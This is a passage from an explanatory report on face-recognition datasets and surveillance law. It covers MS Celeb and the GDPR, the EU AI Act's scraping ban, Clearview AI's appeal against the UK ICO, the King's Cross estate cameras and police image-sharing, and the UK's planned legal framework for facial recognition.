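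The argument for sharing is also incomplete. It gives a reason for universities to have face data, but no reason to deny the people in the pictures a say. Openness also helped large companies, not only groups with less power. Microsoft released MS Celeb, and the dataset's users included IBM, Alibaba and SenseTime.

### Licences and consent

Many researchers treated a Creative Commons licence as a substitute for consent. But in March 2019 Ryan Merkley, the chief executive of Creative Commons, wrote that the licences were designed to loosen restrictive copyright, and that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". He must be right, because the photographer normally owns the copyright and can license a picture without asking anyone in it. A friend took two of the pictures of York in IJB-C, for example. MS Celeb probably lacked even the photographer's permission for many of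 its pictures.

Nobody asked the people in MS Celeb for permission. Asking 100,000 people would have been slow, and many would not have answered, but Microsoft had their names and could at least have announced the list and removed anyone who objected. Although this would have fallen well short of consent, it would have let people like Adam Greenfield object before the copies spread. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wondered whether building a dataset to train surveillance software is itself a kind of surveillance. That description seems too strong for MS Celeb, since nobody has shown that it was used to follow the people in it. It fits the Colorado pictures better, because the researchers there secretly photographed people.

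Murgia returned to Ricanek in her 2024 book *Code Dependent*, where she describes how police stopped him for "driving while Black" when he was a young engineer. She concludes more broadly that AI systems can take away people's sense of agency, individually and collectively. The face datasets are a mild example, since most of the people in them never knew they had a decision to make.

### MS Celeb and Article 9 of the GDPR

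Michael Veale, then a technology policy researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in Murgia's June 2019 story that Microsoft may have broken the law. Microsoft was still distributing MS Celeb after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Article 9 sets the extra conditions for using special category data, and Veale doubted that Microsoft met any of them:

- **Explicit consent.** Microsoft had not asked for any.
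- **Data that people have clearly made public themselves.** Veale thought that the people in MS Celeb had not done this. Appearing in a picture on somebody else's website is not the same as publishing one's face.
- **Scientific research.** The GDPR allows some research under safeguards, but Veale noted that companies had begun to build products with the data.

He also thought that Microsoft had probably taken the site down because its lawyers raised this concern. No evidence for this guess has come out. Microsoft replied that it was not aware of any GDPR implications.

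Veale is probably right about Article 9, because the stated task was to recognise the people on MS Celeb's list, and Microsoft's software had already found and cropped their faces. The strongest objection is that the dataset contained photographs and not face templates. Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow a person to be identified, so Microsoft could say that it distributed pictures and other people made the templates. Even if Veale is wrong about Article 9, a named photograph is still ordinary personal data, and Microsoft would have needed a lawful basis to distribute it wherever the GDPR applied. No regulator is known to have ruled on MS Celeb.

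### The EU's ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban plainly covers a company that gathers every face it can find so that customers can search them.

The ban fits training datasets badly. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban exclude collections that developers use only to train or test models, provided the people in them are not identified. MS Celeb labelled people by name, so it might not qualify for that exception. But it might still fall outside the ban, because Microsoft searched for names on a list and the guidelines treat a search for particular people as targeted. A regulator could reply that a list of 100,000 names is too broad to count as targeted. The Act also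 exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

A university that repeated Microsoft's method today would therefore probably fall outside the ban, though the GDPR would still apply. The ban also covers scraping systems, not the possession of existing collections, so it does not affect MS1MV3 or the copies of MS Celeb.

### Clearview AI in the UK courts

Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of pictures from the internet and made them searchable. A customer such as a police officer can upload a photo of a stranger, get back matching pictures with links to their sources, and use them to find out who the person is. MS Celeb helps software to recognise faces in general, though people often imagine that it was used to identify strangers in this way.

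In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI £7.55 million, after proposing £17 million the previous November. According to IAPP's *ICO lowers Clearview AI fine to 7.55M GBP*, the ICO also ordered Clearview to delete the images of people in the UK and to stop scraping their data from public websites. Since then, the case has been almost entirely about whether UK data protection law applies to Clearview, which has no UK office. The law can apply to a business abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, but Clearview says its customers are foreign police and security agencies.

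Clearview won at the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that the processing was related to monitoring by Clearview's customers, but held that work for foreign governments fell outside the law. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025, holding that the exclusion did not cover a private company serving foreign states, and that automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use can itself count as monitoring.

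Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026) notes in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that the appeal concerns how far the GDPR applies outside its own territory. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The claim about its business is plausible because a face doesn't show where someone lives, so the company might struggle to remove UK residents without removing many other people. Privacy International, which joined the case, argued that serving foreign police does not exempt the company, Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

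Even if the ICO won, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to it. That decision would concern a searchable database of faces and would leave open whether a company may scrape faces only to train a model.

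## King's Cross: the cameras, the police images and the regulator

On 12 August 2019 the FT reported that the King's Cross estate had "multiple cameras set up to surveil visitors", in a passage The Register quoted the same day. Anyone can walk through most of the estate, and its occupants include Google's UK headquarters, the art college Central Saint Martins, schools and shops. A spokesperson for the estate confirmed the story in the present tense: "These cameras use a number of detection and tracking methods, including facial recognition". The Register also asked how many cameras there were, who supplied them and what the safeguards were, but got no answer.

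The next day the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to the estate's owner, the King's Cross Central Limited Partnership (KCCLP), demanding information. KCCLP's chief executive, Robert Evans, gave a different account in his reply on 14 August. According to City AM's *King's Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans*, Evans wrote that two facial recognition cameras had operated on King's Boulevard but had not been used since 2018, and that the company was rolling out an upgraded system. His letter became public only in early September. Until then the developer, Argent, refused to confirm how long it had used the technology or how it handled people's images, as The Independent's *King's Cross developers under investigation for scanning public with facial recognition cameras* reported.

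KCCLP issued a public statement on 2 September. According to the text in Identity Week's *King's Cross firm denies face recognition use*, the two cameras had covered "a single location at King's Boulevard" between May 2016 and March 2018. The company also said it had deleted the last of the data in March 2018 and no longer planned to bring the technology back.

### What the early reports got wrong

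If KCCLP's dates are right, the facial recognition system had been off for about 17 months when the FT's story appeared, so The Register's statement that the landlord was secretly spying on Google's staff was out of date. The scanning had also never covered the whole 67-acre estate. Computer Weekly wrongly counted King's Cross and St Pancras International stations, which are next to the estate, as part of the development.

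Most of the confusion came from the estate's spokesperson, who may have been describing the replacement system. KCCLP could have cleared it up on 14 August by publishing what Evans had just told the Mayor. The dates still rest largely on the company's word. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) later gave the same first and last months for sharing images with the estate. That is decent corroboration, but it doesn't directly show when the cameras were running.

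These corrections do not change the main point of the story. A private landlord had used facial recognition on a London street for 22 months, apparently without the public noticing, and was preparing to start again. City AM reported that KCCLP dropped the upgrade only after the ICO intervened.

### How the system worked

The old system used software from the Japanese company NEC, which the Met and South Wales Police had also used in their own trials. It compared passers-by with a watchlist that included pictures from the police. Argent described the rest of the process to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which had formally requested data under data protection law. BBC News' *Met police admits it lacks records of King's Cross face matches* reports that at least two security officers checked each match, and one was often a police employee. Argent kept data on matches for up to 30 days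 and discarded all other scans instantly. It exchanged data with the police through a secure government email service.

The upgraded system was to look for "flagged" individuals. Evans gave the examples of missing persons and people who had previously committed an offence in the area. The software would blur and delete footage that produced no match, and the company would share information only with law enforcement, according to IAPP.

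Blurring protects passers-by from anyone who watches the footage later, but it doesn't prevent the scan itself. Identity Week reported that the ICO considers the scan to be processing of personal data, whether or not the operator blurs the face afterwards. The check by two officers makes it less likely that a guard will stop the wrong person, but it does nothing for the people who never trigger an alert.

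### The police images

KCCLP said in its statement that the cameras had been used only to help the police. City AM's *King's Cross facial recognition technology 'not used since 2018'* reported that both police forces concerned said they were unaware of any involvement, which conflicts with KCCLP's account.

On 4 September the Metropolitan Police acknowledged that its denial had been "incorrect" and that it had supplied images under "a local agreement" with the estate. According to BBC News' *Met Police gave images for King's Cross facial recognition scans*, the force said that the central team that manages police images had only just learned of this. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, corrected itself in the same week, saying that its local teams had shared pictures of "a small number of convicted offenders" who regularly offended or behaved antisocially in the area.

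The Met said in a report in October that officers in the borough of Camden had shared seven images between May 2016 and March 2018. The police had arrested the people in them and then charged, cautioned, reprimanded or formally warned them, so some may never have been convicted. The Met had no record of whether the cameras ever matched any of these people, or whether officers did anything as a result. It attributed the lack of records partly to the limits of "corporate memory".

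The report also disclosed that the Met had made a new agreement with the estate at the start of 2019 but had shared no images under it. Sian Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly, said the Met was claiming that the agreement had included facial recognition by mistake. She wanted to know what else the two sides were sharing.

By then the Met had written to all its local commands, telling them not to make local agreements on live facial recognition. That was a sensible remedy, because the denial looks more like ignorance than concealment. Camden officers had made a deal that headquarters didn't know about. But that ignorance isn't reassuring, because police employees often helped to confirm the matches.

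Tony Porter, then the surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, was worried about the private companies' side of such deals. Police forces were supposed to tell his office about formal partnerships, and it had already blocked one between police in Manchester and a shopping centre. But nobody was checking who was on a private company's watchlist or how good its equipment was. Porter said he couldn't answer these questions because "there are no standards to support it".

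### How the ICO's investigation ended

The ICO opened its investigation on 15 August 2019. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO launches investigation into facial recognition in King's Cross London* quotes Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, as saying that scanning people's faces to identify them as they lawfully go about their lives is a potential threat to privacy "that should concern us all".

The investigation seems to have ended within five months. The ICO's *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025), an entry in its log of freedom of information requests, concerns "an outcome letter sent to King's Cross in 2019". The ICO released part of the letter to the requester on 13 June 2025. The entry doesn't give the ICO's decision.

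The best evidence of the decision is indirect. In its June 2021 Opinion, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that it had completed six investigations into the planned or actual use of live facial recognition in public places. All the organisations had stopped using it and, where relevant, had given assurances that they had deleted the biometric data. The ICO gave them advice and closed the cases with no further action.

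The Opinion doesn't name the six organisations, but there are strong grounds for inferring that King's Cross was among them. The ICO had sent King's Cross an outcome letter by the end of 2019, so the case should have counted as complete in 2021. KCCLP had stopped scanning and said it had deleted its data. Some of the six cases also fell under the Data Protection Act 1998, as the King's Cross cameras did if the developer's dates are right.

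None of the organisations the ICO investigated fully complied with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer, so closing a case without further action did not mean that the ICO approved of what it had found. If King's Cross was one of the six, the most likely reason for leniency is that the ICO had little left to do. The cameras were off, the data was gone and the company had cancelled the upgrade.

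### Would King's Cross have passed the ICO's tests?

The Opinion explains the law that has applied since May 2018. Its tests can't settle whether the old cameras were legal, but they would have applied to the upgrade.

An operator must first show that live facial recognition is necessary, which means more than useful but less than indispensable. The scanning must demonstrably contribute to the operator's purpose, and the operator must have good reasons for rejecting less intrusive methods. Saving money or improving efficiency is not enough. The old system does badly on this test. There was no record of any matches, so the Met could not show that the cameras had contributed anything, and guards could have learned seven faces from photographs. British Transport Police added more pictures, but only of "a small number" of people.

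Even necessary scanning must be proportionate, so the purpose has to be important enough to justify scanning everyone who passes without giving them a choice. In the old system's favour, it used two cameras at one spot and discarded unmatched scans at once, and the ICO asks operators to limit the area they cover and the time they keep data. But the ICO also asks them to run a system for the shortest time that works, and this one ran for 22 months. Its purpose was also fairly modest, at least where antisocial behaviour was concerned.

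The upgrade is harder to judge because of the missing persons. Finding a missing child could justify much more scanning than spotting someone who once stole from a shop. Evans's letter put both groups on one watchlist, and KCCLP would have had to justify each separately.

The estate did worst on transparency. The ICO expects prominent signs, where possible before people enter the area, explaining that live facial recognition is in use and why, that it processes biometric data, and how people can exercise their rights. Adapting an ordinary CCTV sign is unlikely to be enough. Operators must also tell people on a watchlist that they are on it, unless a legal exemption applies. BBC News asked Argent more than once whether there had been any notices at King's Cross, and Argent would not say, although it would have had every reason to mention any signs it had put up.

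Decision Marketing's *Privacy group urges ICO to spank King's Cross developer* mentions claims that the system was fully compliant with the GDPR. Those claims could only have been about the upgrade, which KCCLP cancelled, so nobody tested them. The lawyer Neil Brown told The Register that the operator would probably have to rely on a provision that allows processing without consent to prevent or detect unlawful acts. That provision might have covered offenders, but probably not most missing people.

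### Facewatch and scanning in shops

After King's Cross, the ICO investigated Facewatch, a British company that supplies live facial recognition to shops, and again closed the case without further action. In *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime*, the ICO stressed that its decision was "not a blanket approval of Facewatch" or of live facial recognition, and that each new use needs its own justification. In May 2023 it wrote to Facewatch again, objecting to the company's claims that the investigation had found it fully compliant.

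Shops can therefore use the technology if they can justify it, but a shop that gets this wrong may not find out until it has scanned its customers for months. Some systems also let companies pool their watchlists, as the ICO noted in 2021. Argent had police pictures to work from, but with a pooled watchlist, a person whom one shop suspects can set off alerts in others without a court or the police having looked at the accusation.

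### Police cameras in 2026

Police use has grown much faster. Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns* gives the policing minister's figure of 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, mounting them temporarily on lampposts and similar structures while officers nearby stopped people who matched the watchlist. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people scanned.

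The suspects included people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) adds that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The evidence that they reduce crime is much weaker, because the Home Office gives no figures for similar areas without cameras, where crime may also have fallen.

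Another of the Home Office's examples shows how far watchlists now extend beyond wanted people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. The other 79 had to account for themselves to an officer, although the police did not find them in breach of anything. This is a different use from looking for fugitives, though many people will think that catching the seven justified the other stops.

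The Met planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In October, the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest linked to press reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December (*Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

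Facial recognition still misidentifies people. In 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station on his way home from work after a camera wrongly matched him with a wanted man. Vickers reports in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* that officers asked for his fingerprints and let him go after about 30 minutes, when he showed them a photo of his passport. The officers evidently gave the alert a lot of weight and left it to Thompson to prove who he was, although supporters of the technology stress that an officer, not the software, makes the final decision.

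### The planned law

Britain still has no law written specifically for facial recognition. On the day the Met corrected its denial over King's Cross, the High Court ruled that South Wales Police's trials were lawful. The Court of Appeal concluded in 2020 that police use needed a clearer and more specific legal framework. The government began consulting on one in December 2025 and published its plans on 4 November 2026:

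- Police could use facial recognition only when they have intelligence that wanted people may be in an area, and when the use is proportionate.
- Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules.
- The police and the private sector would each get a legal code of practice.

The ICO supports responsible police use but wants data protection law to stay central. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop until Parliament has legislated, and it has a point, since the cameras are spreading before the rules exist. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, broadly welcomed the plans, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog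 would have enough resources. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework.

Webster also asked how anyone would enforce the private-sector code. The consultation had dealt only with law enforcement, and Page (2026), in *Two cameras two rules*, argued that the new law must also cover private operators because they scan people in the same public places. King's Cross supports this argument, since rules for the police alone would have applied to the Camden officers who handed over seven pictures, but not to the company that scanned everyone on King's Boulevard to look for the people in them.
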